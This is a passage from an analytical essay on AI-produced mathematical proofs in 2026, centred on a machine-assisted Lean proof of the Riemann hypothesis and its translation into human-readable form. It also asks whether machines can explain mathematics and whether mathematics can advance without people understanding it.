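A simpler proof of the refutation also leaves many of its consequences to be worked out. Computer scientists had proved many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem is hard". Those theorems are still correct, but they no longer give any reason to think those problems are hard, because the hypothesis is false. Someone has to work out which of the problems are hard for a different reason and which have fast algorithms that nobody looked for.

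People had already simplified two of the AI proofs of 2026 when De Toffoli and Duede wrote, after the Riemann announcement, that the AI proofs had given people no insight. Their claim was reasonable at the time for the Riemann proof, but it seems too sweeping for all the AI proofs of that year.

### What Alpöge released

Formal code is harder to make intelligible than a formula or an algorithm, though people had already done it for some proofs. Moradifam reports that early in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and a system called Aristotle together produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 728, and a mathematician named Sothanaphan translated it into an ordinary written argument. The Riemann proof needed the same kind of translation on a far larger scale. Its 17 million lines are probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved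 math’s most famous problem*.

Alpöge released the code with a four-page note but no paper. The note gives the general idea of the argument and a timeline that begins on 6 October, and it thanks Claude warmly. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's admission that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting, and he steered Claude to a situation in number theory that resembled that setting. Claude did much of the technical work from there, using a branch of number theory in which Alpöge says he has little mastery. He warns that his descriptions of those parts paraphrase a machine-written summary and might make no sense.

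Alpöge, who announced the proof, could explain its strategy but not all of its steps, though he had spent months guiding the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions, including a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts his expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

Alpöge also wrote in the note that he had amused himself by generating a prose version of the proof and had reached more than 250,000 pages, a figure that newspapers repeated widely. He considered this version unreadable and did not publish it. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. He later called the page figure a joke, and 60,000 pages was reported instead.

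Neither figure measures how much mathematics the proof contains, because a program can expand formal code into prose of almost any length, depending on how many obvious steps it spells out. The later written versions are a far better guide, and the fullest has about 700 pages.

### How the proof works

Primes thin out as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have long known how quickly they do so on average. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the primes never deviate too far from this average, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The illustrated guide *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it.

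The estimate is an upper bound on a sum over powers of primes. The sum includes every such power n up to some limit y. If n is a power of the prime p, it contributes log p × (y/n − 1), where "log" is the natural logarithm. For y = 10 the contributions are:

```text
n                2      3      4      5      7      8      9
contribution   2.773  2.563  1.040  1.609  0.834  0.173  0.122     total 9.114
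```

A smooth formula predicts this total: y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For y = 10 it gives 9.092, so the actual total is about 0.02 higher than predicted. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is never more than about 0.046 × √y. For y = 10,000,000, this bound is about 146, while the total is about 145 million.

The error is a sum of waves, one for each nontrivial zero of the zeta function. Each wave alternates between positive and negative as y increases, and the real part of its zero determines how fast its height grows. If the real part is ½, the height grows like √y. If some zero had real part 0.8, the height of its wave would grow like y^0.8. When y is 10²⁰, y^0.8 is a million times as large as √y, and the ratio keeps growing. However small such a wave is at first, it must eventually exceed any bound that grows only slightly faster than √y.

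The proof establishes such a ceiling by showing that, for any small positive δ, the total eventually stays less than y^(½+δ) above its expected value. The bound doesn't limit how far the total can fall below that value, but a ceiling is enough because a wave that goes down must come up again. Waves from other zeros might cancel some of the peaks, but a standard technique called the Mellin transform shows that this cancellation cannot continue forever. The ceiling therefore excludes zeros with real part greater than ½. The zeta function's symmetry then excludes zeros with real part less than ½, because a zero with real part 0.2, for example, would have a partner with real part 0.8.

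All of this is classical, and number theorists could have followed it decades ago, but they had no way to prove the ceiling. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the number theorist Baiying Liu (2026), gives the most complete account of how to do it. Liu uses a variant of the sum that includes only numbers leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by a certain multiple of 18,480, then drops about half of those and counts the rest twice, but the principle is the same.

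It relies on a fact about volumes that can be checked on squared paper. Arrows from the origin to (3, 1) and (1, 2) form two sides of a parallelogram with area 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. When all the coordinates are whole numbers, the area is a whole number too, so it is at least 1 unless the arrows lie along the same line. The area is also at most the product of the arrows' lengths, here about 7.07. The lower bound from arithmetic therefore can't exceed the upper bound from geometry.

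Liu compares two such bounds in a space with an enormous number of dimensions, using automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, in place of arrows. A chain of operations called theta lifts carries these functions from one space to another. If the primes exceed their expected total, the upper bound on the volume falls, and it falls once for every link in the chain. Apart from a small correction, the two bounds combine to give

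A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I

where R measures the excess of the primes, m is the number of links, A is a common scale, and L and I are allowances for error. A cancels, which leaves R ≤ (4L + 2I) ÷ m. A longer chain therefore gives a lower ceiling, provided that the errors stay under control. Liu makes m the smallest power of 2 that is at least √y, so for y = 1,000,000 the chain has 1,024 links. Dividing by roughly √y produces the exponent ½ in the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length.

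Most of the proof's length goes into making this comparison exact. The functions don't have whole-number coordinates, for instance, so Liu has to bound the denominators, which requires some of the most advanced tools in modern number theory. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

A reader who has followed this much can say what the chain of theta lifts is for and why it needs about √y links. This is part of the proof's plan, in Hamami and Morris's sense, and nobody could learn it just from knowing that Lean had accepted the code. It does not explain why the allowances L and I are as small as they are, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

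### From code to a written proof

The day after the announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 164-page guide to the proof for readers who know classical number theory, followed a day later by a 265-page version. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a work in progress and an aid to study, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main inequality and works through the simplest case of the construction in full. It reduces the main inequality, the harder part of the argument, to 13 hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so number theorists still had to understand those.

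On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and with colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 files, less than half a percent of the original's length, and six kernels accepted it the next day. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would become massively shorter, likely at once, and he was right about the code. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one, so a proof that is short for a computer to check is not necessarily easy for people to follow. Reading the longer edition at 100 lines an hour would still take 3,000 hours.

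Getting the whole argument into prose took longer. Olga Holtz's paper of 2 December still does not derive the central arithmetic bound, but Liu's paper does. The first version of Liu's paper, dated 27 November, covered only the Riemann hypothesis, and a later version extends the proof to all Dirichlet L-functions. Liu follows the arrangement of Sernau's readable edition but relies only on published mathematics and uses no part of the Lean code as a step.

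| Date | Version | Length | Proves the central bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean library | about 17 million lines | Yes |
| 21 November | Rubinstein's guide | 164 pages | No, assumes it |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's second version | 265 pages | No, reduces it to 13 unproved hypotheses |
| 25 November | Sernau's compact edition | about 76,000 lines | Yes |
| 25 November | Sernau's readable edition | about 300,000 lines | Yes |
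| From 27 November | Liu's paper | about 700 pages | Yes |

Reading 700 pages would take 70 working days at ten pages a day, or almost three years at one page a day. Readers are still the bottleneck, but a determined person could now accept the wait. Under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, a proof must be intelligible, so it would be very hard to say which row of the table contains the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

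Turning the code into prose can also introduce errors that Lean would have caught. Kernels accepted Alpöge's and Sernau's libraries, but they cannot check Liu's 700 pages, and Liu thanks a reader, Kaiwen Jin, for pointing out an error. Such mistakes are much less worrying than they would be in a normal paper on a famous problem, because the theorem is still true if a step in the prose fails, and someone can look in the formal proof for an argument that works.

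Jeremy Avigad's account suggests another test of how well the proof has been understood, which is whether anyone can adapt it to a new problem. On 29 November, within nine days of the announcement, Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released papers that did so, extending the Riemann hypothesis to the zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. Both use the same comparison of volumes. Liu passes to a larger number system and back, while AxiomMath proves the result for one class first and deduces the other from it. They must have understood the argument well to vary it in different ways, but this test can't show how much of that understanding belonged to the people and how much to their software.

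### What people did and what machines did

Machines helped produce every version of the Riemann proof, including those meant to help people read it. Liu credits Codex and Claude with help in drafting, checking references, reasoning and auditing, but does not say which parts they wrote. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* displays all 175,187 files as rectangles. A language model labelled 746 directories for it after reading a digest of the names in them. A separate program guessed which field of mathematics each file belongs to, but its guesses matched a language model's only about half the time. Casey Dunn, a biologist at Yale, had Claude Fable 5.2 write an interactive introduction, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), for readers with no background.

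People's contributions are easiest to see at the beginning and end of each step. Alpöge chose the problem and the direction. Sernau and his colleagues decided to shorten the code. Rubinstein decided to write for classical number theorists and clearly marked what his guide didn't prove. Liu chose to rebuild the argument from the published literature and is accountable for the result. In between, nobody outside these projects can tell how much of the work a person did. The division between human and machine work is clearer for the unit distance disproof, where a model found the argument and named mathematicians reworked it.

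Moradifam expects mathematicians to become less like builders and more like interpreters, who try to extract meaning from what a machine has produced. The Riemann case fits this only partly, because Liu started from a machine's proof but then built a new one, with each step resting on results that people had published. Interpreting a proof in this way also involves building, and the person who does it learns a good deal about the mathematics.

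These four cases support premise 3, since none of the results was intelligible enough at first and somebody had to do more work on each. They are much weaker evidence for premise 4, that only trained people can do that work, because trained people took part each time and nobody tried to do the work without them. An experiment could test premise 4 by giving a model the 17 million lines, asking it to write a paper like Liu's with no human guidance, and checking whether number theorists learned as much from it as from Liu's.

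It is also early to judge how much people have understood. McBurnett notes that on 24 November The Register quoted Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Sernau's shorter proof followed on 25 November and the first version of Liu's on 27 November. On 23 November, Persiflage had written, "Now the work on RH can begin", and compared Alpöge to a visitor who finds a proof in Daniel Litt's library and takes it off the shelf. Persiflage withdrew the comparison after a commenter objected that it left out Alpöge's part in the discovery.

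A complete written proof existed after about two weeks, but Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to distil the ideas. Mathematicians can check the argument by reading Liu's paper, and its outline explains what each of its six parts is for. But a reader who asks why the primes obey the bound will want something much shorter than 700 pages, such as a simple case in which the reason is obvious, or a general theorem from which the bound follows naturally. Rubinstein's worked example is a start on finding such a simple case. Tao's last stage, in which a result gets its best proof and a place in textbooks, has hardly begun.

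Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The turnout shows that many people want to learn, despite Litt's worry about a future in which hardly anyone reads what the machines prove. Most of OpenAI's October results, however, would probably draw a much smaller audience.

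## Whether machines can do the explaining

Premise 4 is that only trained people can turn a correct proof into something others understand. It would be false if AI systems could explain mathematics as well as mathematicians do. In 2026 they usually could not, but it is much less clear that this will last.

### How well AI explains proofs now

Tao describes AI's record on exposition as "decidedly mixed". AI-written papers have nearly flawless spelling, grammar and formatting, but they often explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. They also tend to lack an overview that would help a reader decide whether the argument is worth reading.

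The First Proof referees had similar complaints. Abouzaid and colleagues report that in June some answers cited papers for results those papers don't contain. Several answers to one problem borrowed wording from the problem-setter's previous paper, including its invented terms and labels, without citing it. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that referees in the October round scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, so mathematical errors don't explain most of its low marks for exposition.

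Mathematicians were harsher about the papers OpenAI released in October. The number theorist Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls them "atrociously written", despite "some tremendous ideas". He compares the release to someone dumping the whole classification of finite simple groups in a group theorist's office in 1970, in smudged copies scattered over the floor. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, wrote that the papers seemed to "vary wildly in quality", though he had only glanced at them. He expected checking and digesting them to take months.

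*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) offers a likely reason for the lopsided writing. Models learn from text in which routine steps appear often and new ones do not. The paper proposes that anyone who publishes an AI-generated result should have to add an explanation written by a person, because experts still have a better overview of their fields. The rule is sensible for now, but the paper claims this advantage for experts only at the current stage of AI development.

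Tao also worries that more polished papers can be harder to learn from. When a person writes a paper, the parts they found difficult usually show traces of it, such as an apologetic remark or a paragraph that they have clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls this natural friction and thinks it shows readers where to slow down. AI can remove it along with the typos, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". His example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and eventually he looked forward to reading them.

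Bourgain's papers taught a future Fields medallist a great deal, but we don't know how many other readers gave up. Thurston's papers on foliations were also hard to read, and he thought this was one reason mathematicians left the field. AI systems can also show where the difficulty lies, since they make many failed attempts and a record of these would be useful to readers. AI tools reveal little about how they reached a proof, Tao notes, especially when the company keeps its model's workings secret, but companies could decide to reveal more.

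Some mathematicians already learn from AI. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, among many other uses in research. The models still need a lot of supervision. When one produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, then reads the argument critically.

### AI proofs of Euclid's theorems

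*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI writes differently from people in a consistent way, which readers' complaints can't show. The study used Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook, because each of its 465 propositions has a human proof and a list of the earlier results that the proof uses. Each AI model had to prove every proposition, citing only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. The models weren't given Euclid's proofs, though their training data very probably included them. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

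Li and colleagues measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of citations the proofs share by the number of different citations in either. If one proof cites four results, the other cites five, and three are the same, there are six different citations and the similarity is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The average similarity was about 0.68 between two of the Opus runs and about 0.37 between Opus and Euclid.

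The AI proofs relied much more on the foundations, meaning definitions and basic assumptions, and less on theorems that Euclid had already proved:

| Author | Average length in words | Citations that are to foundations | Proofs by a different route from Euclid's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid, in English translation | 314 | 13% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | about 40% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 40% | 7% |
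| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 47% | 35% |

Proposition 18 of Book V, about proportions, is an extreme case. Euclid argues by contradiction and cites three earlier theorems. The AI proof checks the claim directly from the definition of proportion, so the two proofs share no citations. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up", and it is a plausible cause of the long-windedness readers complain about. They told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems, but this made almost no difference.

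The two similarity figures are less dramatic than they look. The 0.68 measures a model's similarity to itself, and a person who wrote the same textbook three times would probably repeat themselves. Different models were generally more similar to each other than to Euclid, but Euclid is only one human author. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same logical path as his and differed only in how much detail they cited. A beginner might well prefer the added detail when, for example, a proof names a basic assumption that Euclid left unstated.

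Two other studies found signs of the same habit in research-level work. For *Reasoning is topologically simple*, Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026) took 135 of OpenAI's October papers and paired each with a human-written paper from a top journal in the same field. They measured how quickly the ideas in each text come together. Suppose one sentence uses the words "odd" and "square", another "square" and "remainder", and a third "odd" and "remainder". The three words then form a loop, which stays open until a single sentence uses all of them. Kapulkin and Kershaw added up how long such loops stay open and divided by the result for the same words in random order. A lower score means the ideas come together sooner. The human papers had a median score of 0.58 and OpenAI's had 0.72, and the human paper scored lower in 126 of the 135 pairs. They warn that writing style could explain the gap. The human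 papers had also gone through peer review, and the papers in each pair proved different theorems.

In formal proofs, a good lemma saves repetition. If a proof uses a 20-line argument in ten places, writing it out each time takes 200 lines, while proving it once as a lemma and citing it ten times takes about 30. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much of the possible compression proofs achieve, and found 31% for AI-written proofs and 73% for Mathlib. Among proofs that call no automatic routines such as omega, the gap was smaller, with 55% for AI-written proofs and 86% for Mathlib. These results agree with Bessis's complaint that the AI-written code for Viazovska's theorem had no general lemmas for others to use.

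Nobody in these three studies tried to learn mathematics from the proofs. A direct test would give similar readers either an AI-written or a human-written account of the same theorem, then compare how well the two groups solve new problems. No one seems to have published such a test for research-level proofs, so the evidence that AI explains badly consists of expert opinion and indirect measurements. Both support the same conclusion, which is probably right about 2026, but neither measures how much less a reader learns.

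### Whether explanation can be trained for

The best reason to expect the weakness to last is that explanation has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. A company can have a model attempt millions of formal proofs and reward it for each one the kernel accepts. *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, a student essay by Panidapu, points out that generating and verifying proofs both have the clear objective of finding out whether something is true. Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced", and the kernel cannot check whether a proof is enlightening.

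Using people as graders would be slow. If 20 readers spent an hour on each explanation, grading 100,000 explanations would take two million hours, or a year's work for 1,000 people. Most of those readers would also need to know a good deal of mathematics.

But some parts of good exposition can be scored automatically. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, tested this on 382 school-level competition problems. To score a proof for conciseness, they asked a strong model to shorten it as much as possible without changing the argument, and divided the original length by the new one. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3.5, which was the average for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had a model judge which of two correct proofs needed less calculation and which was easier to follow. Models improved on any of these measures when prompted to, but they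 often produced moderately fewer correct proofs.

Aryal notes that models are already trained to write short proofs in formal mathematics, and Claude helped to shorten the Riemann library. But a short proof can be a poor explanation. Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert may want the most compressed version, while a beginner needs the missing steps. Tao expects problems with any such measure because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A model trained only to shorten proofs would presumably learn to leave out as much as it could.

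A better measure is whether readers can go on to solve problems they couldn't solve before. This is close to Avigad's account of understanding as a set of abilities, and it doesn't depend on agreement about style. It would also address Tao's worry about over-polished text. If companies trained models on readers' ratings, a smooth explanation would score well even if people learned little from it. Testing readers a week later would give such an explanation a low score.

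To reduce the cost, a weaker AI model could stand in for the reader. If the model can solve a problem after reading the explanation but not before, the explanation contained something useful. But an explanation that helps a model may not help a person, who gets tired reading hundreds of pages and hasn't read most of the mathematical literature, so human readers would still have to test a sample. Testing 1% of the 100,000 explanations would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year, which a large AI company could easily afford.

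People have never had an automatic grader for explanations either. They learn to explain from other people's questions and blank looks, as Thurston did when he explained his proof to topologists and analysts. AI systems now talk to far more people than any lecturer does. Training without an automatic grader is slower and more expensive, but it is hard to see why that would permanently limit how well machines can explain. Tao's Working Hypothesis also implies that AI exposition will improve considerably, though he treats the hypothesis only as an assumption.

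His last stage, canonicalization, is a harder case. The test of whether a form of a theorem is the natural one is whether other mathematicians use it, and that can take decades. Tao considers this the stage "least amenable to optimization by AI tools". He may be right, because a company can't wait decades for each training signal. But mathematicians have adopted many good definitions within a few years, so some of the evidence comes sooner. A model could also learn from centuries of examples of which definitions lasted.

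### What chess and Go players learned from machines

Even a machine that had every skill a writer needs might have ideas that people can't absorb. Board games are a useful test of this because machines have been better than people at chess for almost thirty years and at Go for ten.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. They looked for patterns in its internal calculations that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and that another AI program could learn from examples. The second test is the same idea as using a model as a stand-in reader.

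For each pattern, they then collected chess positions that illustrate it. In one, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and seems to relieve the pressure on Black, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried different positions. They found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues concluded that the program's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". But the sample was very small, and the players were compared with their own earlier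 results, so some of the gain could come from practice. Less skilled players might also learn less from the same solutions.

The evidence from Go covers many more players. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program based on the new methods came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones. Go players in the Korean army, who couldn't use the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers who could use it did. This makes it much more likely that the software caused the improvement.

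Players may have copied some of the machine's moves, but they also seem to have found good new ones. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise after 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program of this kind, and suggests that they may be copying it. In a 2023 paper in PNAS, however, Shin and colleagues found that moves nobody had played before had become associated with better decisions since these programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* adds that Shin and colleagues saw a remarkable increase in innovation in the openings of human games between 2018 and 2021. Someone who only copied could reproduce the program's openings but would have trouble finding good moves once the game left them.

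Go players learned something, but they did not catch up. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, and no human has passed 3,900. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) studied how a machine's idea spreads among ordinary people. Its 1,155 participants moved through networks of points, receiving a reward or a penalty at each move. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people tend to avoid, in order to reach very large rewards later. In groups without machines, only one participant in 600 discovered it. A simple learning program found it in under five minutes. In 15 other groups, the first generation included three machine players, and later generations learned only by watching someone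 from the generation before. Nine of these groups still had the strategy in the last generation. In each generation after the first, roughly 30% to 50% of the participants could also describe it in words.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people adopt a machine's discovery if it is hard for them to find, easy to learn, and visibly better than what they did before. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a case where this hasn't happened. It works very well, but biologists have gained no new intuition from it.

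Mathematics could resemble either case. A Go player can see from the score that a strange move was good, whereas a theorem that Lean accepts may give a reader nothing to try out. The strategy in the network game fits in one sentence, and nobody knows whether the main idea of every machine proof can be stated so simply. On the other hand, AlphaZero and the network players gave no explanations, so people had to work out the ideas from examples. If people can learn from a machine that only shows its moves, they should learn more from one that can also answer questions.

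Some proofs may still be impossible for any person or machine to explain. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* warns of proofs that are "not merely unread but unreadable", with so many cases and connections that nobody could follow them in a lifetime. If a theorem has only proofs like that, a human explainer would fail too, so the possibility doesn't support premise 4.

### If people are only readers

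Ted Chiang's short story *Catching crumbs from the table*, which Nature published in 2000, is set in a future where a science journal has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people with greatly enhanced minds, have taken over science and share their findings directly from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists read second-hand accounts that puzzle even the most brilliant of them. They spend their careers interpreting the metahumans' discoveries and hope to notice useful applications that the metahumans overlooked.

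Many mathematicians expect a future something like this. But Chiang's scientists are still needed as interpreters because the metahumans make so little effort to explain themselves, and mathematicians might not have that advantage. If the metahumans wrote excellent textbooks for ordinary people, the scientists would understand far more and have much less to do. Mathematicians would be in the same position if machines explained mathematics better than people do.

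People would still be needed as readers. Nobody can understand the Riemann hypothesis on someone else's behalf, so everyone who wants to understand it has to do the reading, which takes work even with a perfect teacher. According to research reviewed in *Explorable Proofs* (2026), good readers of proofs try out examples, connect the steps, and look for methods they can reuse. They are in effect explaining the proof to themselves. The paper also warns that AI can get in the way of this if students accept its word too early. Mathematicians might also keep writing explanations, even if everyone else preferred the machine's, because writing them is one of the best ways to learn.

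Readers would have one job that matters to others, because only they can show whether an explanation works for people. To test an explanation of a result at the frontier of number theory, they would have to know a lot of number theory. Trained mathematicians would therefore have a necessary but modest part in improving explanations, much as patients are needed to test a drug but not to invent it.

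On this reading, mathematicians are still necessary by definition, because the goal is human understanding and understanding advanced mathematics takes years of training. But an engineer who needs a usable theorem, or a student who needs a clear account of one, would no longer depend on mathematicians for it. Thurston saw the mathematician's job as advancing human understanding, and someone who learned a proof from a machine but never taught it to anyone would advance only their own.

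Machines had not reached this point by December 2026. A mathematician who clearly explained one of the better October papers would have given people something that AI had mostly failed to provide. Premise 4 therefore fairly describes that year if "only trained people can" means that trained people still do it best. There is very little evidence for it as a claim about what machines will never be able to do.

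## Whether mathematics can advance without people understanding it

Premise 5, that people's limited capacity limits how fast mathematics advances, is true of the mathematics that people understand. But a machine can use one theorem to prove another before anyone has read either, and if machines can keep doing this, people's capacity doesn't limit the rest of mathematics.

### From one machine proof to the next

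A formal library makes this possible because a proof that cites a theorem needs only the theorem's statement. Four facts about square numbers illustrate how a machine could build on its own results:

```text
consecutive     k × (k + 1) is even for every whole number k.
odd_square      An odd square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8.
three_squares   A sum of three squares never leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8.
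four_times      If n leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8, 4n is not a sum of three squares.
```

To prove odd_square, the machine writes the odd number as 2k + 1. Its square is 4 × k × (k + 1) + 1, and because k × (k + 1) is even, the part before the final 1 is a multiple of 8. For three_squares, the machine also uses the fact that even squares leave remainder 0 or 4 when divided by 8. Three numbers chosen from 0, 1 and 4 never add up to a number that leaves remainder 7. For four_times, if 28, which is 4 × 7, were a sum of three squares, all three squares would have to be even, because odd squares are one more than a multiple of 4 and the total is a multiple of 4. Halving the three numbers would then make 7 a sum of three squares, which three_squares rules out.

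After the kernel checks each proof, the machine stores the statement under its name so that the next proof can cite it. Nobody has to read anything along the way, or confirm that the intermediate statements mean what the machine's builders expected. Suppose the machine had stored a weaker but true version of odd_square, about division by 4 instead of 8. The kernel would reject a proof of three_squares that relied on it, because the sum of three odd squares leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and so does 7. Someone who wants to use four_times needs to read only that statement and the definitions in it.

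Most people could follow all four of these facts in ten minutes. If they were hard theorems, a machine might take a day to prove and check each one, while a person might take 500 hours to understand it, or half a year at 1,000 hours a year. The machine would finish all four in four days if it worked without waiting, but it would take about a year and a half if someone had to understand each theorem before it could start the next.

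The bottleneck formula, min(G, C, H ÷ h), still gives the number of results people understand. But the number of results a machine can build on is min(G, C), which doesn't depend on readers. In the made-up field where 600 results a year pass a check and people understand 200, the library would gain 6,000 theorems in ten years, and people would understand 2,000 of them. Better explanations would raise the number people understand without making the library grow faster.

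*Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* summarizes Yehuda Rav's view that proofs provide methods, constructions and connections to other problems, as well as the statements they prove. But the library contains the proofs as well as the statements, so a machine can search them for methods too.

The best evidence that machines already work this way is Alpöge's Lean library for the Riemann proof, in which machine-written theorems rest on others that nobody had read. Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups also relies on a library of AI-written definitions. But each was a single project, and Torres notes that an expert guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof. There seems to be no documented case of one AI system finding a theorem that another had proved and using it, unprompted, to prove something new.

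So far, people have usually helped carry ideas from one project to the next. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, a panel discussion recorded at the July congress, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich says that a week after the unit distance conjecture was disproved, people used the techniques from the disproof to settle the sum-product problem, which is about how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. Aryal's finding that AI-written proofs reuse lemmas much less than Mathlib does also suggests that machines don't yet write good material for other machines to build on. But a kernel accepts a cited theorem whether a person or a machine proved it, so these obstacles are probably temporary. Machines can already advance mathematics within a single project without anyone reading their work, and it is hard to see what would stop them from doing so across many projects.

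### Using theorems and answering for them

People who think understanding is still indispensable can reply that a theorem is useless until somebody knows when it applies. The Leiden Declaration calls mathematicians' expert knowledge "essential" for using mathematics effectively. Gowers quotes and strongly endorses this passage in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*.

OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, is no reason to worry that water in a real pipe could reach infinite speed, though someone who read only the announcement might. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who works on equations of this kind, writes that the solutions in the proof are highly unphysical and most probably unstable, though nobody has established that they are unstable. He thinks the result teaches us little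 about real fluids. It would be much more useful to know that fluids stay well behaved outside an exceptional set of starting conditions, and that problem was still open.

But Klainerman also observes that physicists and engineers use the concepts, equations and methods of a theory and rarely care about the exact statements of theorems, let alone the proofs. If he is right, they have never needed anyone to explain every proof to them. They need an account of the theory that includes its assumptions.

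Suppose a theorem guarantees that a type of bridge will stand as long as its steel stretches in proportion to the load. A proof checker can confirm the theorem, but only a test can show whether the steel in a particular bridge does stretch this way. Somebody has to know about the condition and arrange the test. This requires some knowledge of what the theorem states and a good deal of knowledge about steel, but no knowledge of the proof. A machine that knew enough about both the statement and steel could advise the engineer as well as a mathematician could.

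If a bridge designed with AI-generated mathematics collapses, people will want someone to answer for it. Klainerman thinks researchers should direct the AI systems they use, judge the significance of the results and take responsibility for the work. Gowers is less sure that this will always make sense. He imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves the problems it finds there, and formalizes its solutions so that nobody can seriously doubt them. He sees nothing in such a result for a person to take credit or responsibility for.

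Gowers has a point about the theorem, but a person or an organization still has to be accountable for the decision to open the bridge, because a computer program can't lose its licence or go to prison. Whoever is accountable doesn't need to have understood the proof. Engineers already approve designs that rely on software whose code they have never seen, and they can defend themselves if they had good reason to trust it. Having several independent kernels accept a theorem is a better reason than most. So accountability requires people, but they are mostly engineers and officials, and few of them need to be mathematicians.

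*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) gives a broader practical reason for mathematical training. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, writes that twenty years ago society needed mathematically trained people to build complicated systems, and that it will still need them to keep people in charge of systems that machines have built. He wants them throughout industry, government and everyday life, as several layers of protection against blindly accepting what machines recommend.

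This is a stronger argument than the ones about bridges, because people who can't follow any quantitative reasoning have to defer. But it supports teaching many people a moderate amount of mathematics, and gives much less reason for anyone to study the latest proofs. It also becomes harder to rely on as machines improve. A simple program can check a formal proof written by a far more capable system, but most decisions about bridges and budgets can't be checked this way.

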